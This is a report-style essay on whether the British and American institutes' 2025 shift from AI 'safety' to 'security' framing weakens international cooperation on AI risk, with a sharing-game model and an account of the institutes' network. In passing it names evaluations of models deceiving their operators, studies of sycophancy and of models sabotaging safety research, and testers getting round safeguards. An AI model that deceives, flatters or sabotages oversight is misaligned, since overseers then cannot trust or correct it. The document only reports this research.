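# How security framing affects international scientific cooperation on AI risk

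## Background: from safety institutes to security institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. According to TIME, Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other countries followed. The institutes formed an international network a year later. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Cooperation between the institutes had barely begun, and the change raised the question of whether governments that treat AI as a national security matter can keep studying its risks together.

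*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, lists three functions: evaluating advanced models, researching safety, and sharing the findings with ministers, companies, the public and other countries. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Staff might check whether a model gives real help to someone planning a cyber-attack, or whether it can deceive the people who operate it. The institute is not a regulator. It does not certify models as safe and has no say over whether companies release them.

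Companies give the institutes access to their models by voluntary agreement. Much of the value of this access lies in testing models before release. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers look for capabilities that an ordinary user would not reach.

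### Safety framing and security framing

Safety framing presents AI risk as a hazard that all countries share and can study together, whoever builds the system. A clear official example is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation". The declaration mentions deliberate misuse but names no hostile state.

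Security framing means presenting AI risk as a threat to the nation from adversaries, criminals or foreign models that security bodies should handle. The U.S. Department of Commerce used this framing when it renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute as CAISI. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the department told CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems".

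The two framings can cover the same danger. The signatories at Bletchley were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and so are the security agencies. What differs is who counts as a partner in dealing with it. The words themselves are also slippery. In its 2023 paper the British government defined AI safety very broadly, as understanding and preventing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. It defined AI security narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack, theft or leaks. On those definitions, research into AI-assisted bioweapons was safety work. When ministers began to call the same research "security" in 2025, they meant the security of the country. (Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both ideas.)

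### From Bletchley to the two renamings

Governments at the Bletchley summit of 1–2 November 2023 promised to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. At the next summit, a smaller group, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, backed cooperation based on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity" in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. They listed what their institutes might exchange, including information about models' capabilities and limits, data sets, and the evaluations themselves. China did not sign the statement. On 21 November 2024, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose *Mission Statement*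 (2024) builds on the Seoul text. The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the first renaming on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications": chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

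For other countries, the more important changes were in the speech itself. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said he had told the institute to test models from any country, and that the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. The 2023 paper had promised to make the institute's work "available to the world", although it too allowed the institute to withhold anything it could not share safely.

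Kyle also insisted on continuity. He said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and in Munich he kept loss of control on the list of subjects, calling it a potential catastrophe. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) described the institute's remit as the priorities the team had "always focused on". That description is mostly right. The 2023 founding paper named four areas for evaluation: capabilities useful to attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Only the second clearly shrank, because it had included biased outputs and discrimination, which Kyle now left to other parts of his department. The links with defence and intelligence were not new either, since the founding paper already provided for them. AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the large AI companies, nevertheless saw the defence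 partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in the military. Kyle described the partnership's task as assessing what the models can do, which is different from deploying them.

The American change followed on 3 June 2025, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, justified it differently. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised to free innovators from them. The new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), contains neither "safety" nor "security", but the security framing appears in its tasks. CAISI would compare American systems with those of adversaries, follow the spread of foreign models, search those models for backdoors (hidden functions that an outsider can trigger), and develop tests with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. It would also resist "burdensome and unnecessary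 regulation" of American technology by other governments and help to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The list includes no joint research with other countries' institutes.

CAISI remained inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the same core mission under a new name. The record of its testing work supports MacKenzie's reading. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the centre's budget was $10 million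 in fiscal 2026, as in the two years before. In Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, two sources said that it went on testing models as it had under President Biden. Carvao's reading fits the international tasks much better.

A later American renaming is a reason not to read too much into a label. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order gave the new term the same legal definition as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

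### Membership, sharing and agenda

Three measures make it possible to say whether cooperation has weakened, and in what respect.

Membership is who may take part. It was already uneven at the start, with a broad group at Bletchley and a much smaller one in the Network. A loss would mean that a government no longer has its seat, or that a few allies have stopped sharing work that was open to every member.

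Sharing refers to the information or models that participants may exchange. The Seoul list is a fair baseline. It would be a loss if an institute stopped publishing its results, sent them only to allies, or could no longer obtain a model for testing. British testers appear to have come close to losing access to models in autumn 2026, when the press reported that the White House had asked two American developers to withhold new models from them (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Withholding is not always a loss, though. Under selective disclosure, an institute publishes how it ran an evaluation but withholds details that could help misuse, such as the questions in a biological test set, so scientists elsewhere can still learn from the method.

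The agenda is the set of risks the participants work on. A loss here would mean that a risk was dropped from the joint list while remaining just as serious. The British institute, AISI, dropped bias from its agenda in 2025 but kept loss of control, and it still works on risks well beyond weapons and crime. In April 2026 it published a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and another on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

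These measures can change independently. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share more information on AI risks, partly through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). This increases sharing between the two countries, but Japan and Kenya, which belong to the Network, have no access to those channels.

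### Why the cause is hard to establish

Suppose two institutes stop exchanging test results a few months after one changes its name. The new framing may be the cause, but at least three other things were changing at the same time.

The American and British institutes were both renamed after a change of government. The American renaming came less than five months after Donald Trump returned to office, while his administration was revising policy on trade, regulation and alliances as well as AI. Any change in how American officials deal with foreign institutes could come from those wider policy changes rather than from the renaming. In Britain, a Conservative government founded the institute and a Labour government renamed it. A further reorganisation in July 2026, set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, moved the British institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office and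 broke up the department that had housed it.

Commercial and strategic rivalry was also growing. Weeks before Kyle's Munich speech, the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the industry with a cheap and capable model, and Kyle mentioned this near the beginning of the speech. Lutnick's department asked CAISI to report on the state of international competition.

The models were also becoming more dangerous. Kyle said that in 2024 models had for the first time performed at PhD level on chemistry and biology questions, and that testers had found ways round the safeguards of every model they tried. Such results are more sensitive than earlier ones, and a government might restrict them whether it called the work safety or security. Danger can also encourage countries to cooperate. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes Kendall, Kyle's successor,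 as saying that many countries wanted to learn from AISI after it tested Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that could exploit security weaknesses.

Rivalry and dangerous models can reduce cooperation, and they also give officials reasons to adopt security framing. Cooperation could therefore decline as security language spreads, even if the language contributes nothing to the decline.

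Timing gives some indication of whether the renamings affected cooperation. China's absence from the Seoul statement came nine months before the Munich speech, so neither renaming can explain it. A long delay should also raise doubts about a renaming's role. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, a year after the American renaming, and people closer to the president had sidelined the centre. Timing is an imperfect guide, though, because officials can think in security terms long before they change a name, and the consequences may take years to show.

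Australia and Canada kept "safety" in the names of their institutes, and both have signed agreements with the renamed British one. The Australian agreement of May 2026 covers research findings, information on frontier capabilities and possible staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. A new name evidently does not prevent cooperation between close allies. It may still matter between rivals, but these agreements provide no evidence on that. Britain and America both renamed their institutes, but AISI continued to publish in 2026, while the American centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The comparison is loose because AISI also has almost six times the funding, by Transformer's count.

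Officials' stated reasons are the most direct evidence but also the easiest to doubt. Kyle had strong incentives to present his change as a clarification, and Lutnick to present his as a liberation. Their general explanations are weaker evidence than a reason given for a particular decision, such as refusing to share a test set because of its contents. Officials sometimes give no reason at all. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section on CAISI's testing agreements from its website without explaining why.

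## The arguments: does cooperation need a cooperative framing?

The argument over the two renamings rests on a wider disagreement about why rival governments cooperate. Some writers think countries will work together on a danger only if they describe it as a shared one, and that talk of adversaries drives them apart. Their opponents think fear and self-interest are enough, and that security language makes cooperation easier to defend at home. More sceptical writers think interests determine whether countries cooperate, and that the choice of words changes little.

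### Cooperative framing as a condition of cooperation

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, begins with the Bletchley Declaration's claim that AI risks are international and call for international cooperation. They then explain why governments find cooperation so hard. AI promises military and commercial advantages, so countries and companies are in an arms race that none of them can slow alone. They point to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking a bargain whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. No outside authority can enforce a bargain between great powers.

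If they are right, language that makes officials more conscious of the race should make cooperation harder. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how this could happen. Once officials treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, a question with many reasonable answers, such as how strictly to regulate developers, becomes a question of national survival with only one patriotic answer. Governments then put off domestic rules that might slow their companies and avoid binding international limits for fear that a rival will ignore them. The United States prefers export controls and voluntary pacts among allies, while China endorses general principles and objects to any framework that might contain its progress. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, connects this to the security dilemma, a concept from international relations in which steps that one state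 takes to protect itself alarm others, who respond in kind, leaving them all less safe.

Abiri's main example of the damage is the Bletchley Declaration, which he reads as containing one binding commitment, to meet again. The example is awkward for his argument, because if a declaration written in the language of safety still produced little more than a promise to meet, cooperative wording was not enough to secure firm commitments. Abiri could answer that the signatories already thought of AI as a race in 2023, despite what they signed. That is plausible, but it would mean that officials' beliefs mattered more than their wording.

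Abiri also opposes only one version of security framing, the belief that a country becomes safer by getting ahead of its rivals without rules. Howard Lutnick's promise to free American innovators from regulation expresses that belief, whereas Peter Kyle's Munich speech was mainly about testing for threats. Abiri accepts that AI poses real threats to national security and argues for stricter rules on that ground, citing cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The subjects that the British institute, AISI, kept after its renaming would fit his argument quite well.

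Abiri writes about regulation and treaties. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, the international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, applies a similar argument to scientific exchange. It argues that once governments describe AI as a race, speed takes priority over work on common risks, transparency declines, and sharing information becomes politically sensitive. It adds that countries then duplicate one another's research and are more likely to overlook new dangers. In another essay, Tsinghua CISS accepts that treating China purely as a rival may help American politicians agree with one another, but warns that it leaves less room for practical cooperation.

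These essays describe a clear mechanism but do not measure it. A Chinese institution also has obvious reasons to want Washington to drop the language of rivalry. Chinese leaders use that language too. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, worry about secrecy and falling standards. Both work at AI Now, the institute that criticised AISI's defence partnership. Companies conceal how they build their models and armed forces classify how they use them, so outsiders can check neither. Supporters of rapid adoption justify this as necessary to stay ahead of China. Meanwhile, general tests of what a model can do are replacing engineering tests of whether a particular system is safe for a particular job. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this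 with aviation, where a regulator approves a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and never certifies "vehicles" in general. The paper names AISI among the bodies that have taken the general approach. They argue that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards will cause more security failures because the two interact. For example, adding a commercial model to a military system gives attackers new ways in.

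Their paper only partly supports a return to the old language. They also blame the "AI safety" movement, which in their view borrowed established engineering terms and emptied them of content. They write about American defence and say little about exchanges between countries, but their point about classification applies there too. If a defence ministry becomes a partner in testing, its secrecy rules may come with it, and foreign scientists will be among those who can no longer see the results. However, the history they recount is evidence against any simple link between rivalry and low standards, since American engineers worked out the first formal methods of nuclear risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union.

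### Security framing as a reason to cooperate

Defenders of security language often argue that rivalry is a reason to talk. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported the views of former American officials who wanted official US-China talks on AI to go ahead. It appeared in July, before the talks had resumed. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a form of "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". She argued that talking to Chinese officials would show Washington where China was going with AI, how it was getting there, and where it was succeeding and failing.

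This case for cooperation doesn't depend on goodwill, and a politician can make it to a hostile legislature. Chu's own remarks show its weakness. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities and learning how to exploit them. A Chinese official who reads that has good reason to say less at the next meeting. If each side justifies the talks at home as intelligence-gathering, they may survive politically but produce very little sharing.

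The columnist Catherine Thorbecke offers a more balanced version in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, September 2026). She thinks trust between Washington and Beijing is unrealistic and instead proposes "mutual visibility", in which each government knows what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about it, so that suspicion does not become an excuse for reckless acceleration. She cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, who expects each side to assume the worst if it cannot see what the other is doing on safety. Thorbecke also wants to keep the talks separate from the trade dispute, so that neither government can exchange safety promises for chips or lower tariffs.

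Thorbecke thinks the main obstacle is Beijing's experience of American security policy. Washington has cited national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and Chinese officials fear that it will use AI safety in the same way. A social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China. American security policy has therefore made the word "safety" suspect too, and returning to the older vocabulary would not by itself reassure Chinese officials. Security framing also cannot be a purely neutral description, because the other side reacts to it.

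The case for a security framing is easier to make among allies. Some findings, such as an unrepaired weakness in widely used software, are too dangerous to publish, but officials with security clearances can share them through existing channels such as the Five Eyes. A science ministry committed to openness might have to keep such findings to itself. However, closed channels help only the countries that belong to them.

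Defenders of security framing also say that it maintains support among politicians and voters. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* provides some evidence for this, reporting that the public's view broadly matches the White House's description of a race for dominance. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which most American voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead. The two findings are compatible, since a person can want the country to lead and still want rules. They suggest that American politicians have more freedom in their choice of language than the race argument assumes. Security tasks also did not bring CAISI a larger budget.

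#### The deterrence argument

In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang took the appeal to self-interest much further in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project before that happened, by covert operations, cyber-attack or physical force. Because each power knows that the others would do this, none dares to rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, the rivals need not trust one another, but they do need measures to keep the standoff stable, including clear communication.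 Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended the paper against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose both racing and this form of deterrence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) They accept that MAIM differs from a race, because mutual deterrence slows both sides, but object that it risks military escalation. If the leading AI projects became very resistant to cyber-attack and sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

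In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, questions another premise on which such threats depend: that states can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time to prevent systems smarter than humans.

Even if deterrence works, it only partly supports the general case for security framing. It gives rivals a reason to limit what they build and to explain what would provoke them, but hardly any reason to exchange test methods or safety research, and a state that fears sabotage has a motive to hide its projects. The argument is more relevant to agreements about restraint, or to a channel for governments to warn each other of incidents, than to the scientific cooperation described in the Seoul statement.

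### Interests before labels

The sceptics' favourite example is the Cold War. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy centre, notes that Washington and Moscow worked to prevent accidental nuclear escalation and to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They were open adversaries, but both knew that a launch caused by a misunderstanding would be devastating. On this account, shared fear produced the cooperation, and friendly language was unnecessary. The safety of the most capable AI models could be a similar subject for the United States and China, because a serious failure would hurt both.

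Interests also vary by subject, which a single label for the whole field conceals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (McGurk, Singer and Trager, 2025) concludes that the risks and benefits of working with a rival depend on the area of research. Some contacts have continued although official language has hardened. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a meeting of American and Chinese researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai in March 2026.

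There are two good replies to the sceptics. The first is that states act on what they believe their interests to be, and framing helps shape those beliefs. An official who hears every week that a foreign model is a threat may come to see a joint test as a concession. The second is that when a change of framing comes with new partners and new disclosure rules, as AISI's did, it can alter what an institute shares even if nobody's underlying interests have changed.

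### An illustration: two states with safety findings

A small game, with numbers invented for illustration, makes the disagreement precise. Two states each hold AI safety findings that would help the other, and each must decide whether to share them without knowing what the other will do. If both share, each gains 4. If both withhold, each gains 2. If only one shares, it gains 1 and the other gains 3.

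Let *p* be one state's estimate of the chance that its rival will share. Sharing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average, and withholding is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.5, so a state that thinks its rival more likely than not to share should share too. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each state does best by matching what the other does, so the obstacle to sharing is doubt about whether the other will share.

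Now suppose that the states also care about relative gains, meaning what each gains compared with its rival. Let each subtract *w* times its rival's payoff from its own. At *w* = 0.2, for example, mutual sharing is worth 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 to each of them. Withholding from a rival that shares is worth 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, because that rival gains only 1. In general, sharing pays when

*p*(4 − 4*w*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − 3*w*) ≥ *p*(3 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)(2 − 2*w*),

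which simplifies to

*p* ≥ (1 + *w*) / (2(1 − *w*)).

The threshold rises from 0.5 at *w* = 0 to 0.75 at *w* = 0.2 and 1 at *w* = 1/3, where only certainty that the rival will share is enough. Above that, withholding is better whatever the rival does, and the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma that Druzin, Boute and Ramsden describe.

The model can include fear of a joint disaster by lowering the payoff for mutual withholding. If two states that both withhold their findings may miss a danger, that outcome might be worth 1 to each instead of 2. The condition for sharing then becomes *p* ≥ 2*w* / (1 − *w*), and at *w* = 0.2 the threshold falls back from 0.75 to 0.5.

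| Weight on the rival's gain (*w*) | Least *p* for sharing to pay, if mutual withholding is worth 2 | Least *p* for sharing to pay, if mutual withholding is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| above 1/3 | never | never |

Security framing can therefore make sharing harder or easier to justify. Sharing becomes harder to justify when officials stress the rival, which raises *w*, and easier when they stress a danger to both countries, which lowers the value of mutual withholding. Lutnick's statement about adversaries' AI mostly stresses the rival. A warning that criminals might use any country's model to attack hospitals would also be about security, but it would stress a shared danger.

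The last row of the table shows that above *w* = 1/3, no amount of fear of mutual withholding will produce cooperation, because a state that expects its rival to share would still prefer to take the findings and give nothing back. To choose otherwise, the state would also have to believe that withholding is dangerous even when its rival shares. Suppose that the disaster can also reach a state that withholds while its rival shares, so that its payoff falls from 3 to 2. At *w* = 0.5, sharing was never worthwhile before, but now it is if *p* is at least 0.5. Officials in a bitter rivalry would have to be convinced that their own secrecy could hurt them, which is harder to show than that AI is dangerous.

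Framing can also change *p*. If American officials describe Chinese models as tools of malign influence, Chinese officials may expect less cooperation from Washington and lower their own estimate of *p*, even if nobody's payoffs have changed. This is the strongest argument for cooperative language. Thorbecke's mutual visibility addresses the same problem, since a government that can see its rival sharing has less to guess about.

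The game leaves out a lot. States deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a partner that withholds findings. They can also share only part of a finding, which reduces what a rival can gain by taking without giving. And some safety research might directly strengthen a rival's models, in which case sharing would do a state more harm than the game's payoffs assume.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result in a larger model, though about a different decision. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and the model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. It varies how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how harmful a loss of control would be, and how uncertain the states are that anyone can build such a system. When the states think losing control would do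 little harm, both race, especially if they are nearly level. As the perceived harm rises, the race can become a game of trust, in which both would rather pause but each fears that the other will not. When it is higher still, each pauses in its own interest. If the winner gains less over the loser, pausing makes sense at a lower level of perceived harm.

The larger model supports the sceptics because it allows self-interest alone to produce restraint. It also undermines them, because the authors stress that states act on their *perception* of the cost. They argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, expert statements and opinion polls. These are evidence of the views of researchers and the public, but much weaker evidence of the views of the officials who would have to agree to a pause. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life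 Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

### Does wording change what people want?

Neither Roussel and colleagues nor the sharing game settles whether a change of wording alters anyone's preferences. One experiment, in a survey report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), comes close to testing this. The report was published in January 2019, before any of the institutes discussed here existed.

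GovAI's chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment in which American respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some of them then read one of three short news articles, assigned at random. The first took the nationalist position that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One called for more investment in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other called for working hard to cooperate with China, for instance through joint research or common safety standards, even if the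 United States had to give up some of its advantages.

The article with Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and its readers favoured cooperation over military investment by a significant margin. The nationalist article and the appeal to common humanity changed little. On average, respondents agreed weakly with both military investment and cooperation, and their answers on the two were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). Many people therefore saw no contradiction between arming and cooperating.

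The result gives modest support to the idea that a shared danger is a more persuasive reason than shared humanity, but it is hard to conclude more from it. The Hawking article also warned of catastrophic war but had no comparable effect, so the danger message alone cannot explain the difference. The articles also had different speakers and differed in the rest of their text. Every respondent had already read about an arms race, so the experiment cannot show how people answer when nobody mentions one. It measured opinion among the American public, while decisions about the institutes' work belong to officials, who know more and have careers at stake. Musk's warning also lowered support for military spending without clearly raising support for cooperation, which is the outcome that matters here.

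The same survey asked how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on particular problems. The average answers ranged only from 40%, for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, to 48%, for making AI systems share human values. The public at the time evidently thought cooperation about equally likely on the subjects that McGurk and colleagues would have governments decide case by case.

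### What each view predicts for the cases

If cooperation needs a cooperative framing, members of the international network of institutes should exchange less after the 2025 renamings. Countries outside the Five Eyes would notice the loss first, and the agenda would narrow towards weapons and cyber-attacks. Those who favour security framing would expect exchange to move into closed channels, with less published but perhaps more of substance shared between governments. If interests rather than framing determine cooperation, the changes should follow the arrival of new governments or more dangerous models, with no particular break at the renamings.

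Joint testing gives a finer measure because institutes must decide what to show one another. If security language makes sharing itself suspect, joint tests should become rarer or their published reports less detailed, even on harmless subjects. If institutes act purely on their interests, they should keep testing together wherever they all benefit from a common method, and hold back only where the contents of a test could help an attacker.

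Close allies are a better test of the case for security framing than of the case for cooperative framing. Supporters of security framing say it will give trusted partners access to models and information that a civilian institute could not obtain, whereas nobody claims that security language divides close allies. If Britain's access to American models depends on what the White House and the developers want at a given moment, that would favour sceptics of security framing.

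China was absent from the Seoul statement before either renaming, which suggests that the cause was rivalry, or at least beliefs about rivalry that the official language did not express. The view that wording matters would be supported only if China's exclusion had clearly deepened after February 2025.

The dialogue between the American and Chinese governments is the hardest case for the view that cooperation needs a cooperative framing, because both governments speak of AI in terms of national strength. If their talks still produce an incident channel or an agreed list of dangers, security framing is compatible with at least limited cooperation. Chu and Thorbecke would expect talks like these, narrow and conducted without trust. The theory behind the sharing game also implies that such talks should be more likely after an event that frightens both governments, and should stall when either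 side starts using them as leverage in the trade dispute.

If official suspicion spreads to universities, a concern raised in the Tsinghua essays, joint research by American and Chinese scientists would probably decline in all areas. If national interests determine cooperation instead, such research would probably hold up better in areas where a joint paper gives neither country a new capability.

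Nuclear weapon safety and influenza virus sharing reverse the usual pairing of subject and language. Nuclear weapons are a security matter on any definition, while influenza is a health threat to every country. If cooperation depends on a cooperative framing, governments should have shared viruses more readily than knowledge about warhead safety.

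## The international network of institutes, 2024 to 2026

The Network was less than three months old when Britain renamed its institute. Its members include both renamed institutes and governments that kept the word "safety". Six of the ten members are outside the Five Eyes. If security framing weakens cooperation between partners, some of the effect should be visible in the Network.

### The founding

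Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The ten founders were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and were potential members, but neither had joined when the Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

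In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described themselves as technical organisations that would advance AI safety, help governments understand the risks and suggest ways to minimise harm. They chose four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems; common testing practices, perhaps with joint tests; shared ways of interpreting test results; and the inclusion of countries at every level of development, by giving them information and technical tools. They qualified all four promises with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no government committed to sharing anything in particular. They did not name a specific danger, referring only to "potential global risks".

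The San Francisco meeting had a more concrete agenda. NIST's fact sheet, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, lists three topics: synthetic (AI-generated) content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment. Governments and charities promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, aimed at preventing child sexual abuse material, non-consensual sexual imagery, fraud and impersonation. Members agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, including transparency and reproducibility. They had also finished a first joint test, on a model from Meta. Technical experts from the member governments did the work with developers, academics and scientists from governments outside the Network. The United States took the chair.

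In the same fact sheet, the Biden administration announced a taskforce to test AI models for national security risks. The taskforce included the American institute, the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, and one of its purposes was to stop adversaries from misusing American technology. American officials were therefore using both framings at once, and the other nine members of the network still signed the mission statement.

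Outsiders hoped for much more than the members had promised. *Safer together* (2024), an essay by members of The Future Society, a policy group, suggested that the institutes could set up emergency communication for AI incidents and recognise one another's evaluations, so that developers would not face the same tests in every country. It also proposed a secretariat to run the Network, but warned that "political shifts or diplomatic tensions" could lead institutes to stop collaborating. Donald Trump returned to office two months after the San Francisco meeting.

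### Who came to the meetings

Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American institute and chaired the Network, resigned after the inauguration. According to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, the United States remained the chair country, but nobody filled her post. The institutes' directors held their first full assembly in February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit, and discussed the need for a new chair. Ilott, who then led the British institute, said he was interested in the role. Neither THE AI's article nor J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists the delegates, so it is unclear whether the Americans sent anyone to Paris.

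The Network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, alongside a machine-learning conference. It was their first meeting since the British and American institutes were renamed, and the head of the South Korean institute had acknowledged speculation about the Network's future beforehand (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) listed nine participants, including the United States. Kenya was the only member missing from the list. The members agreed to continue their joint safety research although national policies were diverging (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). They also elected Ilott as chair from November.

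In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, together with representatives of industry and technical organisations. The Network held its fifth meeting in February 2026 in India, which is not a member. J-AISI reports that the heads of the institutes discussed how to run the Network in future. Before that meeting, CAISI said it would keep advocating American interests in the Network's discussions, including those in India.

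The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, once more alongside a machine-learning conference and with companies and civil society groups present. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the United States as a member but does not say which members attended. The Japanese institute's slides from the same month (J-AISI, 2026) still show ten members. American participation is therefore certain for the Vancouver and San Diego meetings, but only American membership is on record for Seoul. The uncertainty about Seoul matters more because the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments the month before.

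### How "safety" left the name

In Vancouver, the two governments that had renamed their own institutes tried to change the Network's name to match. The Americans proposed replacing "Safety" with "Standards" and the British wanted "Security", THE AI reported. Japan, Singapore and South Korea, all outside the Five Eyes, objected and blocked both proposals, and the members put off the decision until December. The Network never added "Security" to its name.

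In October, before the name changed, the head of the South Korean institute, Kim Myuhng-joo, said that the institutes were turning from hypothetical threats posed by the underlying models towards malicious uses of AI, and that cooperation remained strong despite changes in American policy (Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). This was a security agenda, although his institute still had "safety" in its name.

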